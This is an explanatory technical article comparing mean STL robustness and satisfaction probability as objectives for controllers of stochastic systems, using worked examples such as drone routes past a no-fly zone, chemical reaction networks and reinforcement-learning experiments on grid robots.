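# Expected robustness and satisfaction probability as objectives for controllers under random dynamics

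## What does it mean to meet a specification when outcomes are random?

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on real-valued signals over time, such as "always stay 1 metre from the wall for 10 seconds". Engineers use it to specify what a robot, vehicle or heating system must do, and then to check or design the controller. STL gives each run of the system both a verdict, met or not met, and a robustness ρ, the signed margin by which the run meets the requirement (ρ positive) or violates it (ρ negative).

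Under random disturbances, a single controller produces many different runs, and so many different values of ρ. Optimizing the controller therefore requires choosing which feature of their distribution to optimize. One option is the mean, called mean robustness or expected robustness. Another is the satisfaction probability p, the probability that a run meets the requirement. Other objectives depend only on the worst runs. The choice matters because these objectives can favour different controllers.

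### Systems, policies and trajectories

A controlled system has a state, such as a position or a room temperature, which changes at each time step in response to a control input and to chance. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues, 2017) covers the linear case, X(t+1) = A(t)X(t) + B(t)u(t) + W(t), where X is the state, u is the input and W is a random disturbance. Its test case is a building's heating and air conditioning. A trajectory is the sequence of states from one run. A policy is the rule that picks the input or action at each step.

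A Markov decision process is a more general model of the same situation. It consists of states, actions, a reward function, and the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) uses one whose probabilities the learner does not know.

They also point out that a policy often needs to know more than the current state. Suppose an agent at x = 2 must get above x = 3 at some point before a deadline. With one step left, it should head straight for the target, but with the whole period ahead, the best policy may move away first and come back later. For some formulas, the policy needs recent history as well as the current state and the time remaining.

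### Predicates, operators and the margin ρ

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a condition of the form μ(x) ≥ 0 for some real-valued function μ of the state. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the example of a robot that must stay within range of a wifi router. There μ is the radius of the wifi zone minus the robot's distance from the router. Larger formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators that carry a time window. "Always" over [a, b] requires the condition at every moment of the window, and "eventually" requires it at one moment at least. (A further operator, "until", requires one condition to hold up to the moment when another takes over.)

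Robustness follows the structure of the formula from the inside out:

| Formula | Robustness ρ |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | the value μ(x) at that time |
| not φ | −ρ of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| always φ over [a, b] | the minimum of φ's robustness over the window |
| eventually φ over [a, b] | the maximum of φ's robustness over the window |

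*Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (Renganathan, 2026) gives the example of a chemical plant whose temperature must always be at least 20 degrees. One trace reads 21, 23, 22, 21, 24. The margins are 1, 3, 2, 1 and 4, and "always" takes the minimum, so the robustness ρ is 1. A second trace reads 21, 23, 19, 22, 25, with margins 1, 3, −1, 2 and 5, so ρ = −1. The second trace is warmer than the first at the last two readings, but this does not offset the reading of 19.

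If the specification also requires the temperature to eventually reach 23.5, the two requirements are joined by "and", so ρ is the smaller of their margins. The first trace peaks at 24, a margin of 0.5 on the new requirement, so ρ drops from 1 to 0.5. The second trace peaks at 25, a margin of 1.5, but its margin on the original requirement is −1, so ρ does not change.

Operators can be nested. Aksaray and colleagues consider an agent on a line that must visit region A (between 5 and 6) and region B (between 1 and 2) every 3 minutes over a 10-minute mission. In STL this is "always over [0, 7], eventually over the next 3 minutes in A, and eventually over the next 3 minutes in B". Their first example signal has ρ = 0.35, so the shallowest required visit went 0.35 inside its region. Their second signal misses B in the first three minutes and has ρ = −1. Each region is 1 unit wide, so no signal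 can score above 0.5 on this formula, but a signal that fails badly can score far below zero. Many STL formulas have this lopsided range, which affects any average of ρ.

### What the sign and the size of ρ guarantee

A trajectory meets the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, the trajectory may do either. In Renganathan's example, the predicate x ≥ 5 holds at x = 5, where ρ = 0. Its negation also has ρ = 0 there but is false.

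The size of ρ also has a meaning if the predicates measure distance. *Learning-to-Fly* (2020), which deals with collision avoidance for urban aircraft, states as a corollary that if a trajectory has robustness ρ > 0, every trajectory that stays within ρ of it at each time step also meets the formula. These trajectories form a safe tube of radius ρ around the original, though the true safe tube may be wider. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the min/max rules give a lower bound on the true tube's radius, and uses this bound because the exact radius is hard to compute.

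When the predicates are not distances, the engineer chooses the scale of ρ. One can write "at least 20 degrees" as x − 20 ≥ 0 or as 10(x − 20) ≥ 0. The same trajectories satisfy both versions, but the second multiplies ρ by ten. In a formula that joins a temperature limit to a distance limit, rescaling one part can change which part sets the minimum. So mean robustness, unlike satisfaction probability, depends on how the engineer wrote the predicates. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2013) therefore treats the choice of these functions as an integral part of the formula.

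### Robustness as a random variable

An STL formula applies to a single trajectory, so deciding whether a random system meets it requires a further rule. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) sets out the strictest rule, under which a system meets a formula only if every trajectory it can produce, however improbable, has ρ ≥ 0. This works for disturbances with a known bound. But if the disturbance to a room's temperature is normally distributed, arbitrarily large shocks have some probability, and no heating controller can meet "always below 25 degrees" under this rule. Since every controller fails, the rule gives no way to choose among them.

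The alternative is to fix the policy and treat ρ as random. Each run draws its own disturbances, which together with the policy determine the trajectory and therefore ρ. *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, a 2020 paper, describes both readings of STL for a stochastic system, with satisfaction as a Bernoulli variable (a yes or no with some probability) and robustness as a real-valued one. Lindemann and colleagues prove that this holds in discrete time without extra assumptions, and in continuous time under mild conditions on the formula and the trajectories.

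Because of the ambiguity at ρ = 0, Renganathan bounds the probability that the system meets the formula instead of equating it with a probability about ρ. It is at least the probability that ρ > 0 and at most the probability that ρ ≥ 0. All three probabilities are equal whenever ρ has no chance of being exactly zero. In a system with finitely many states, ρ can equal zero with positive probability, so the usual convention of taking p as the probability that ρ > 0 can underestimate the probability of meeting the formula.

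Lindemann and colleagues draw six possible paths for a delivery robot that must visit two regions in order and avoid two others. One path clips a forbidden region and has ρ = −0.15, one barely misses it and has ρ = 0.01, and the other four have ρ = 0.25. If a policy produced these six paths with equal probability, its mean robustness would be about 0.14 and its satisfaction probability p would be 5/6. The path with ρ = 0.01 counts as much towards p as a path with ρ = 0.25, though a slight gust would make it fail.

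The values of ρ from many runs form a histogram, with ρ along the horizontal axis. The mean is its balance point, p is the share of its area to the right of zero, and the lower tail is its left-hand end. Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk both summarize that tail. Lindemann and colleagues plot such a histogram for an electrical circuit in which a capacitor starts at 5 volts and must be at or below 1 volt from two seconds onwards. The resistance is random, between 0.5 and 1.5, and mostly near the low end. Because the voltage only falls, ρ is 1 minus the voltage at two seconds, which is 0.91 for the lowest resistance and −0.32 for the highest.

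Lindemann and colleagues report that the margin is smaller than about 0.38 in at most 10 percent of cases. The mean margin calculated from their distribution is about 0.66, and roughly 3 runs in 1,000 fall below zero. All three figures are satisfactory here, so a designer would hardly care which one to quote.

Bartocci and colleagues have a less comfortable example, from one of the first papers to extend robustness to stochastic models. It concerns a simple network of chemical reactions in which the number of molecules of one species settles at either a high or a low level, depending on chance. The formula requires the count to rise to at least 300 within 10 time units and then stay there for 15. The histogram has two humps. Runs that meet the formula have an average ρ of 169.89, runs that violate it average −239.52, and p is 0.4552. The overall mean follows from these three numbers:

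0.4552 × 169.89 + 0.5448 × (−239.52) ≈ −53.2

The reported mean of −53.15 describes neither group of runs. The probability alone would also mislead, since a system hovering around 300 could have the same p without a second peak. For any policy whose ρ is never exactly zero, mean robustness equals p times the average margin of the successes plus (1 − p) times the average margin of the failures. A policy can therefore raise its mean by succeeding more often, succeeding by a larger margin or failing by a smaller one, but only the first changes p.

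Aksaray and colleagues pose two separate problems, one to find the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the specification and one to find the policy with the highest mean robustness. Farahani and colleagues use both quantities in a single problem. They put robustness in the objective when the margin matters, and constrain the probability to stay above a lower limit when only satisfaction matters.

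### Why the average trajectory is not enough

Checking an STL formula on the average of random trajectories can give a badly wrong result, because the minimum of an average is not the same as the average of a minimum. Averaging first is still appealing because random trajectories are awkward to plan with.

Suppose a system runs for two time steps and its state x must be at least 0 at both, so the margin at each step is x itself. A fair coin flip decides whether x is +1 and then −1, or −1 and then +1. The mean margin at each step is 0, so the average trajectory is exactly on the boundary, with ρ = 0. But every actual run has one step at −1, so ρ is −1 in every run, the mean robustness is −1, and p is 0.

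If we add 0.5 to every margin, the average trajectory has a margin of +0.5 at both steps and meets the requirement. Each run still falls to −0.5 at one of the two steps, so the policy always fails.

In general, the mean of the minimum is at most the minimum of the means. On every run, the smallest margin is no larger than the margin at any given step, so its mean is no larger than the mean margin at that step. The two quantities are equal when the same step has the smallest margin on every run, but they differ when that step comes early on some runs and late on others, as with the coin.

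For "eventually" and "or" the inequality reverses, because these take a maximum. If the coin system only had to be at or above 0 at one of its two steps, every run would have ρ = +1, while the average trajectory would still have 0. Similarly, a robot that passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time never touches it, but its average path goes through the middle of the obstacle. For a formula that mixes "always" with "eventually", the average trajectory can give a value that is too high or too low, so no simple rule reliably corrects it.

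The 2017 paper by Farahani and colleagues makes this mistake in a theorem for disturbances with a known range. The theorem is meant to bound the mean of −ρ from above by replacing each random term inside the min/max expression with an upper limit on its mean. In the original two-step coin example, this bound is 0 even though −ρ is 1 on every run. The bound also fails when each step has its own coin toss, because the mean of −ρ is then 0.5. A controller chosen by minimizing the bound can therefore have a lower mean robustness than the bound implies, although the paper's constraint on satisfaction probability does not rely on it. For normally distributed disturbances, the paper uses a different bound, built from higher moments, that does not swap the mean with the min/max.

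## How can the policy with the highest mean robustness fail most often?

Computing ρ on every run before averaging avoids that mistake. Maximizing the mean can still produce a policy that often fails, because wide margins on the successful runs can outweigh many failures. Three invented policies, A, B and C, show how this happens.

### Three routes past a no-fly zone

A drone must fly past a no-fly zone without entering it. The formula is "always outside the zone", so ρ is the drone's minimum signed distance from the border during the flight, in metres.

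Policy A flies over open ground and usually stays 2 metres outside the zone, but on 12 flights in 100 a crosswind pushes it 1 metre inside. Policy B follows a sheltered path 0.1 metres from the border. It enters the zone on 1 flight in 100, but then goes 6 metres inside. Policy C usually passes 0.6 metres from the zone, but goes 0.2 metres inside on 4 flights in 100.

| Policy | ρ in success | ρ in failure | Mean robustness | Satisfaction probability p | Worst outcome |
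|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | −1.0 | 1.64 | 0.88 | −1.0 |
| B | +0.1 | −6.0 | 0.039 | 0.99 | −6.0 |
| C | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.568 | 0.96 | −0.2 |

Mean robustness ranks the policies A, C, B, and satisfaction probability reverses that order. A designer who maximizes mean robustness therefore gets A, which enters the zone twelve times as often as B. The worst outcome, in the last column, gives a third order, with C first, and measures of the lower tail build on it. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2022) treats the mean as one risk measure among several.

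B's satisfaction probability of 0.99 depends on a margin of 10 centimetres, so it is not enough to show that B is the right choice and the mean is wrong. Renganathan shows that a small disturbance to a process leaves its satisfaction probability nearly unchanged if little probability lies near ρ = 0, but B has 99 percent of its probability there. Suppose the drone's map misplaces the border by 0.15 metres, so that every flight passes 0.15 metres closer to the zone than planned. A still succeeds on 88 percent of flights and C on 96 percent, but B fails every time. All three means fall by the same 0.15 metres. The mean is therefore stable under errors of this kind, while p can fall from 0.99 to 0.

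### What the mean trades for satisfaction

Splitting the mean into successes and failures, as with the chemical network earlier, shows where A's lead comes from. With m⁺ for the average margin in success and m⁻ for the average depth of failure, written as a positive number, the mean robustness E[ρ] is

E[ρ] = p·m⁺ − (1 − p)·m⁻

(If some flights have ρ exactly zero, they add nothing, and the share with ρ < 0 replaces 1 − p.)

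Successes add 1.76 metres to A's mean robustness, and failures subtract 0.12. For C, successes add 0.576 and failures subtract 0.008. Compared with C, A therefore gains 1.184 metres from its wider successes and loses 0.112 from its more frequent and deeper failures. With the same margins, A's mean would stay above C's even if A entered the zone on 47 percent of flights. With its present failure rate, A would have to go more than 9.9 metres into the zone each time it failed before C's mean was higher.

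In this formula, if m⁺ and m⁻ stay fixed, raising p by one percentage point raises the mean by 0.01 × (m⁺ + m⁻), which for C is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 metres. Raising m⁺ raises the mean by p times the increase, and p is close to 1 for C. For C, one more percentage point of satisfaction probability therefore raises the mean about as much as 0.008 metres of extra margin in successful runs.

Cutting C's failures by a quarter, from 4 flights in 100 to 3, improves the mean as much as moving its successful flights 8 millimetres further out. A learning algorithm that maximizes the mean will make whichever improvement is easier to find, which is probably the extra 8 millimetres. Larger margins can offset many more failures. If C's successful flights passed at 1.0 metres instead of 0.6, its p could fall from 0.96 to 0.70 and its mean would still rise, from 0.568 to 0.64.

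| Policy | Gain in mean from one more point of p | Extra success margin that offsets one lost point |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 m | 0.034 m |
| B | 0.061 m | 0.062 m |
| C | 0.008 m | 0.008 m |

The rate is highest for B because its failures are so deep. When failures are shallow, as with C, a failure and a narrow success contribute almost equally to the mean. This can make sense if a 0.2-metre incursion really is only slightly worse than a near miss. But if the operator loses its licence for crossing the border at all, the mean gives failure far too little weight.

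Even these rates somewhat overstate how much fixing failures raises the mean, because they assume that an average failure becomes an average success. When ρ varies continuously, the easiest failures to fix are often those with ρ just below zero. Moving a flight from −0.01 to +0.01 metres turns a violation into a success but raises its ρ by only 0.02 metres. If such flights make up one percent of the total, fixing them all raises p by 0.01 but the mean by only 0.0002 metres.

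### When the two objectives agree

Some pairs of policies leave nothing to trade. Suppose one policy is at least as likely as another to have ρ > x, whatever threshold x one picks. Then its p is at least as high, because p is this probability at x = 0. Its mean is at least as high too, because the mean adds up the same probabilities over all thresholds:

E[ρ] = ∫₀^∞ P(ρ > x) dx − ∫₋∞⁰ P(ρ ≤ x) dx

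Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. It holds, for instance, when an improvement to the controller raises ρ on every flight, whatever the wind. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) claim that the policy with the highest mean also has the highest p under certain assumptions. One of these is an ordering of this kind between the states of the system, not between policies.

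No policy among A, B and C dominates another. B is more likely than C to exceed thresholds from −0.2 up to 0.1, a range only 0.3 metres wide that includes the satisfaction threshold of zero. For thresholds just above 0.1, C's probability of exceeding them is 0.96 and B's is zero. B's advantage over C therefore depends on the satisfaction threshold falling within that range.

A designer can move the threshold deliberately. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this for temporal robustness, a score for how well a run meets the timing requirements of a formula. It sets a minimum δ > 0 and looks for the policy with the highest probability of scoring at least δ. Applied to the drone's distance, the same idea can select any of the three policies:

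| Required clearance δ | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0 m | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.96 | B |
| 0.5 m | 0.88 | 0 | 0.96 | C |
| 1 m | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | A |

If the operator is concerned that B flies too close, they can express this directly by requiring a clearance of 0.5 metres, which selects C. Maximizing the mean also avoids B, but it selects the policy that fails most often.

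The objectives also agree if ρ follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same standard deviation σ under every policy. With mean μ, the satisfaction probability is then

p = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its centre. Since Φ is increasing, a higher mean gives a higher p when σ is the same. This is a special case of dominance, because one distribution is the other shifted to the right.

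When the spreads differ, p ranks policies by μ/σ instead. A policy with a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres has p = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84, while one with a mean of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres has p = Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. The second policy has the higher p despite having half the mean, because its standard deviation is a quarter as large.

The ratio is a poor guide to satisfaction probability when ρ is not Gaussian. For A, B and C it is about 1.68, 0.06 and 3.62, which puts C first and B last, although B has the highest p. Fitting a Gaussian to B's mean and standard deviation would give a satisfaction probability of 0.53 instead of 0.99, and the same fit for A would give 0.95 instead of 0.88. There is no general reason to expect ρ to be Gaussian, because it comes from minima and maxima over time and because a run may fail in a quite different way from how it succeeds.

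### What a high mean does guarantee

A high mean is not empty of information about p. Suppose ρ can never exceed some value M. Successful runs then contribute at most M each and failures contribute less than zero, so E[ρ] ≤ p·M, and therefore

p ≥ E[ρ]/M

For A, M is 2 and the bound is 1.64/2 = 0.82, against a true p of 0.88. For C, the bound is 0.568/0.6, or about 0.95, close to the true p of 0.96. For B, the bound is only 0.39, because the single deep failure cancels more than half of what the successes contribute to the mean.

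These figures use each policy's own best outcome as M. A designer who does not know that outcome needs an upper limit on robustness from the formula itself. For the region-visiting formula of Aksaray and colleagues, that limit is M = 0.5. A policy with a mean of 0.45 on that formula must satisfy it at least 90 percent of the time, while one with a mean of 0.1 might satisfy it only 20 percent of the time. The no-fly zone formula has no such limit because a drone can fly any distance from the border, so a few very wide flights could raise the mean to any value. Similarly, a high p does not rule out a very negative mean unless failures have a maximum depth L, in which case the mean is at least −(1 − p)·L.

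If the variance σ² is available, Cantelli's inequality gives a bound that needs no maximum. It limits how much probability can lie far below the mean of any distribution. Applied to the distance from a positive mean μ down to zero, it gives

p ≥ μ²/(μ² + σ²)

The bound is 0.74 for A, 0.004 for B and 0.93 for C. It is lower than the Gaussian estimate because it has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance, including one that puts all its failures at zero. Like the Gaussian estimate, it increases with μ/σ, so a designer who wants the guarantee should reduce the spread as well as raise the mean.

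I expect this inequality to help mainly when the mean and variance come from a mathematical model. Anyone who estimates them from simulated runs can estimate p directly by counting the successes in the same runs.

### Clipping and rescaling

Most of the disagreement comes from large values of ρ, so a designer can remove it by capping them. Clipping ρ to ±0.1 replaces everything above 0.1 with 0.1 and everything below −0.1 with −0.1. In the drone example every success has ρ of at least 0.1 and every failure is deeper than 0.1, so the clipped value is +0.1 with probability p and −0.1 otherwise. Its mean is

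0.1·p − 0.1·(1 − p) = 0.1·(2p − 1)

which ranks policies by p. For A, B and C it equals 0.076, 0.098 and 0.092. With a wider clip, the ranking gradually returns to that of the ordinary mean:

| Clip | A | B | C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 m | 0.076 | 0.098 | 0.092 | B |
| ±0.5 m | 0.380 | 0.094 | 0.472 | C |
| ±1 m | 0.760 | 0.089 | 0.568 | A |
| none | 1.640 | 0.039 | 0.568 | A |

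B leads only until the clip reaches about 0.11 metres. C then leads until about 0.75 metres, and A leads above that. The clip level sets how much extra margin counts. With a clip of ±0.5 metres, more clearance raises the objective only up to half a metre, which may be closer to what an operator wants than either p or the full mean.

When some runs end close to the border, ranking policies by mean robustness clipped to ±c only approximates ranking them by p. A run with ρ between −c and c keeps its own value instead of being set to −c or c, an error of at most c. The clipped mean therefore differs from c·(2p − 1) by at most c times the probability that ρ lies in that band. If two policies have similar p and many runs in the band, this error can determine which ranks first.

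The units can matter as much as the clip, but multiplying all the margins in a formula by one common factor, as in a change from metres to feet, does not change the ranking of policies. Varnai and Dimarogonas, in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call a rule for "and" scale-invariant if multiplying all its terms by a common factor multiplies the result by that factor. The minimum has this property, so every policy's mean changes in the same proportion.

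Rescaling only one predicate, however, can change which policy has the highest mean. Suppose the drone must also meet a deadline, so ρ is now the smaller of its clearance in metres and its spare time. A takes a longer route and always arrives half a minute early, while C always arrives 3 minutes early. If the engineer measures spare time in minutes, A's successful flights have ρ = min(2, 0.5) = 0.5, and its mean drops to 0.88 × 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.32. C's clearance is still smaller than its spare time, so its mean stays at 0.568, and C now has the highest mean.

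If the engineer measures spare time in seconds, A has 30 to spare and C has 180. Clearance is now the smaller margin for both, so A's mean returns to 1.64 and exceeds C's. The flights are the same, so the satisfaction probabilities stay at 0.88 for A and 0.96 for C. Anyone who maximizes the mean robustness of a formula with several parts therefore also decides, intentionally or not, how many seconds are worth a metre.

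### How mean and probability moved together in models of cells

In practice, mean robustness and the satisfaction probability p often rise and fall together. Bartocci and colleagues measured this in 2013 on their chemical system with two stable levels, changing one setting at a time and estimating both quantities from 10,000 runs at each value. When they varied the threshold that the molecule count must reach, from 50 to 600, the correlation was 0.8386 and the points followed an S-shaped curve. When they varied the rate of a reaction that produces the molecule, the correlation was 0.9718 and the relation was nearly linear.

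These results are weaker evidence for the mean than they look, because the mean and p could not have moved in opposite directions in either experiment. Raising the threshold by 10 lowers ρ by exactly 10 on every run, so the mean falls by 10 and p can only fall or stay the same. Speeding up production can only raise the mean and p or leave them unchanged, because one can run the slow and fast versions on the same random events so that the fast one never has fewer molecules. So one system dominates the other in every comparison, unlike in the choice between A and B, where one option has wider margins and the other fails less often.

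The journal sequel, *System Design of Stochastic Models using Robustness of Temporal Properties* (Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2016), models the daily clock of a single-celled alga, in which protein levels rise and fall. The formula requires a high level to be followed by a low one within a certain time window, and then a low level to be followed by a high one. This case is more informative because moving the first window earlier or later does not automatically help or hurt every run, so mean and p could have diverged, but their correlation was 0.9841.

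Both papers nevertheless warn that a large mean can go with a small p. In the two-level chemical system, for example, lowering the threshold from 300 to 150 would raise ρ by 150 on every run and lift the mean from about −53 to about +97. If few runs settle between 150 and 300 molecules, p would hardly change from 0.46. The mean would then be well above zero even though the system fails more often than not, because the successful runs end far above the threshold and the failures can fall at most 150 below it.

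The sequel also maximizes mean robustness and reports how this affects p. The search starts by estimating the mean at several randomly chosen settings from 100 simulated runs each. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the mean at untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Each new trial uses the setting where the prediction plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest, and the search stops when new trials bring no improvement.

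The clearest success was a small gene circuit that responds to a signal with a pulse of protein. The formula requires the protein's concentration to stay above 0.7 for 1.5 time units and later to settle below 0.3. With the original settings, the pulse was too short, the mean was −0.2198, and only 0.14 percent of runs met the formula. Bartocci and colleagues then adjusted how quickly the protein breaks down to maximize the mean, without including p in the objective. Over ten repetitions, the median result had a mean of 0.1239 and a p of 0.942. Adjusting a second setting as well raised the median p to 0.973.

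The ten one-setting searches ended with similar mean robustness, between 0.1187 and 0.1358, but p ranged from 0.899 to 0.999. The resulting circuits therefore fail anywhere from about once in ten runs to about once in a thousand. The bound from the maximum would not have helped much, because a concentration cannot fall below zero, so the requirement to settle below 0.3 caps ρ at 0.3. With that cap, a mean of 0.1239 guarantees only that p is at least 0.41.

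In the alga model, the search adjusted the formula's time windows but not the model itself. For one of the two windows, the highest mean robustness it found was 0.0113, with a median satisfaction probability of 0.689, so about three runs in ten failed at that setting. The paper does not report a search for the highest satisfaction probability, so it is unclear whether fewer runs would have failed with another window.

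The mean robustness of a policy like B is also hard to estimate from 100 runs. There is a 37 percent chance that none of B's 100 flights fails, in which case the estimated mean is 0.1 instead of 0.039. With two failures, the estimate is −0.022. A search could therefore accept or reject such a policy because of one or two flights.

To avoid choosing a policy with a high mean but a low p, Bartocci and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the mean whenever p falls below a chosen floor q. The penalty is proportional to the shortfall q − p, and they set its strength by hand after a few trial runs. If the floor for the drone is 0.95, B and C meet it and A falls short by 0.07. With a strength of 10, A's score drops from 1.64 to 0.94, which is still higher than C's 0.568. With a strength of 20, A's score drops to 0.24 and C ranks first. A and C tie at a strength of about 15.3 when ρ is measured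 in metres, or about 50 when it is measured in feet.

The floor on p made no difference in the two-level chemical system. The 2013 paper maximized the mean while requiring p to stay above 0.75, and reached an average robustness of 348.97. The sequel dropped the requirement and reached a median of 350.6. Every run succeeded in both papers, because both searches pushed the production rate close to its upper limit, where the lower of the two stable levels disappears.

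## What does maximizing satisfaction probability reward, and why is it hard to learn?

A designer who mainly wants the system to succeed often can maximize p itself instead of the mean. This amounts to giving each run a reward of 1 if ρ is positive and 0 otherwise:

p = E[1{ρ > 0}]

The indicator 1{ρ > 0} equals 1 on runs with positive ρ and 0 on all others. Since p and mean robustness are both expected rewards, similar learning algorithms can maximize either. But the reward for mean robustness is linear in ρ, while the reward for p jumps from 0 to 1 at ρ = 0.

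### What the 0/1 reward leaves out

The step is flat on both sides of zero, so neither a wider margin of success nor a shallower failure changes p. Policy B's p would still be 0.99 if its successful flights passed 10 metres from the no-fly zone instead of 10 centimetres, or if its failures went 6 centimetres into the zone instead of 6 metres. Over 100 flights, B typically enters the zone once and C four times. Under the 0/1 reward, C's record is four times worse, although B's one incursion is thirty times deeper than any of C's.

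Maximizing satisfaction probability treats all failures as equally bad, which is right for some tasks. If a courier robot must reach a parcel locker before it closes, arriving a second late is no better than arriving an hour late.

The 0/1 reward does not distinguish between policies when no policy can satisfy the formula. Suppose a drone must land within 60 seconds but needs at least 70. A policy that lands after 71 seconds and one that never takes off both have p = 0, so both count as optimal. Jones and colleagues give this as a reason to maximize mean robustness, which would select the policy that comes closest to meeting the deadline.

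### No signal before the first success

A learning algorithm has the same problem with a formula that can be met, until one of its runs happens to succeed. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, show why. They adjust the policy's parameters θ in the direction

∇p = E[1{ρ > 0} · ∇ log P_θ(run)]

where P_θ(run) is the probability of the run under the current policy. The algorithm estimates this average from a batch of runs and so makes the actions in successful runs more likely. If no run in the batch succeeds, every term is zero and the policy stays as it was.

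The first success can take many episodes. Suppose a task needs six visits in order, and a randomly exploring robot makes each one in time with probability 1/4. On average, only one episode in 4,096 succeeds, and the chance of seeing no success in 1,200 episodes is about 75 percent.

The signal also weakens when a policy is nearly perfect. The probability that all 20 flights in a batch succeed is 0.82 for B and 0.44 for C. When they all succeed, every reward is 1, so the rewards don't distinguish better flights from worse ones.

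### Learning from recent history

Jones and colleagues compared the two objectives on a simulated robot that moves between the cells of a grid. The robot chooses up, down, left or right, but its heading is random within a range around the chosen direction. The learner is not given the resulting probabilities.

Their formulas have the form "eventually ψ" or "always ψ", where checking ψ takes a fixed number τ of time steps. The learner's state therefore lists the last τ cells the robot occupied, which is enough to tell whether ψ has just been met. Longer histories require many more states. If the robot can stay put or move to one of four neighbouring cells, remembering four cells instead of one multiplies the number of states by up to 125, and remembering 30 multiplies it by up to 5²⁹, or about 2 × 10²⁰.

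The learning method, batch Q-learning, is a variant of Q-learning. Q-learning estimates how well the robot will do after taking each action in each state, and this estimate is called a Q-value. Standard Q-learning adds up rewards over time, but the robustness of "eventually ψ" is a maximum over time. Batch Q-learning therefore waits until an episode ends, then works backwards through it. The new value at each step is the larger of the score of the latest τ cells and the value of the next step. The score is 1 if those cells satisfy ψ and 0 if not when maximizing p, and it is their robustness when maximizing the mean. For "always ψ", the new value is the smaller of the two numbers instead.

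Jones and colleagues prove that these values converge, but the limit matches the stated objective only for the 0/1 score. Suppose a robot with an "eventually" formula has already reached a margin of 0.5 and moved on. It can now take a safe route to a margin of 0.6, or a risky route that ends at 1.0 or 0 with equal probability. Since ρ is the maximum over the whole run, the risky route gives 1.0 or 0.5, a mean of 0.75, and is the better choice. The backward calculation leaves out the 0.5 already achieved, so the risky route gets a value of only 0.5 and the robot takes the safe one. This cannot happen with a 0/1 score, because nothing after a success can improve on it. The "robustness" policies in the experiments therefore maximize something close to mean robustness, but not always the mean itself.

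### Two experiments with opposite results

In the first experiment, the robot had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for the next few steps. One policy was trained on each objective for 300 episodes, then tested in 500 runs without random exploration. Both policies succeeded in every test run. The policy trained on satisfaction had a mean robustness of 0.229 and the one trained on robustness had 0.262, each with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The gap is about five times its standard error, so the policy trained on robustness keeps a slightly wider margin.

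The paper explains the similarity by the fact that a robot deep inside a region is more likely to remain there for the next three steps. That would suit a task of staying in the region, but this formula requires the robot to leave. A simpler explanation is that the robots reached a blue region often enough while exploring to learn from the 0/1 reward.

The second experiment required the robot to visit both a blue and a green region in every 4-unit window over a period of 12 units. After 1,200 episodes, the results were far apart:

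| Training objective | Satisfaction probability | Mean robustness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 0 | −0.643 | 0.208 |
| Mean robustness | 1 | 0.105 | 0.074 |

The policy trained to maximize the satisfaction probability p never succeeded, while the one trained on robustness settled into a cycle between the two regions and always succeeded. Jones and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit. When the objective is p, a run that almost completes the cycle scores 0, the same as a run that goes nowhere near either region. They describe this training as essentially a random search until the first success. When the objective is robustness, the run that almost completes the cycle gets a less negative score than the other run, so the algorithm reinforces the actions that led to it.

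They also point out that the advantage applies to limited training. With unlimited training, the policy that maximizes p must have a p at least as high as any other policy. The experiment therefore shows that one objective was easier to learn, not that its optimum is better.

The exploration schedule may have contributed to the result. In the second experiment, the probability of a random action was 0.9 to the power t, where t is the iteration. If t counts episodes, this probability fell below 1 percent after 44 of the 1,200 episodes. In the first experiment, the base was 0.995, so the probability was still 22 percent after all 300 episodes. Ending exploration early probably hurts an algorithm that depends on finding a success by chance more than one that can improve from near misses. The paper reports one trained policy per objective, so it is unclear how often the 0/1 learner would fail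 if training were repeated.

Later work still trains controllers on robustness to make them succeed more often. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks such as a small drone that must hit a ping-pong ball into a target. The method differentiates through the simulated physics to calculate how a small change in each action would alter a smoothed version of ρ. This derivative can indicate how to adjust the actions in a failed run, whereas the derivative of a 0/1 reward is zero almost everywhere. The method trains several policies at once, sharing improvements between them while also pushing them towards different behaviour. The training objective is mean smoothed robustness, but the evaluation counts successes. The method had the highest average success rate on five of six tasks. The comparison included reinforcement learning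 with intermediate-progress rewards that large language models wrote and refined.

Partial credit from ρ also has gaps, because the robustness of an "always" requirement depends only on the worst moment. Tang, Zhang and colleagues call this information masking in *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In the second trace from the earlier chemical plant example (21, 23, 19, 22, 25 degrees, with a required minimum of 20), the robustness of the run so far drops to −1 at the third reading and stays there as the temperature recovers.

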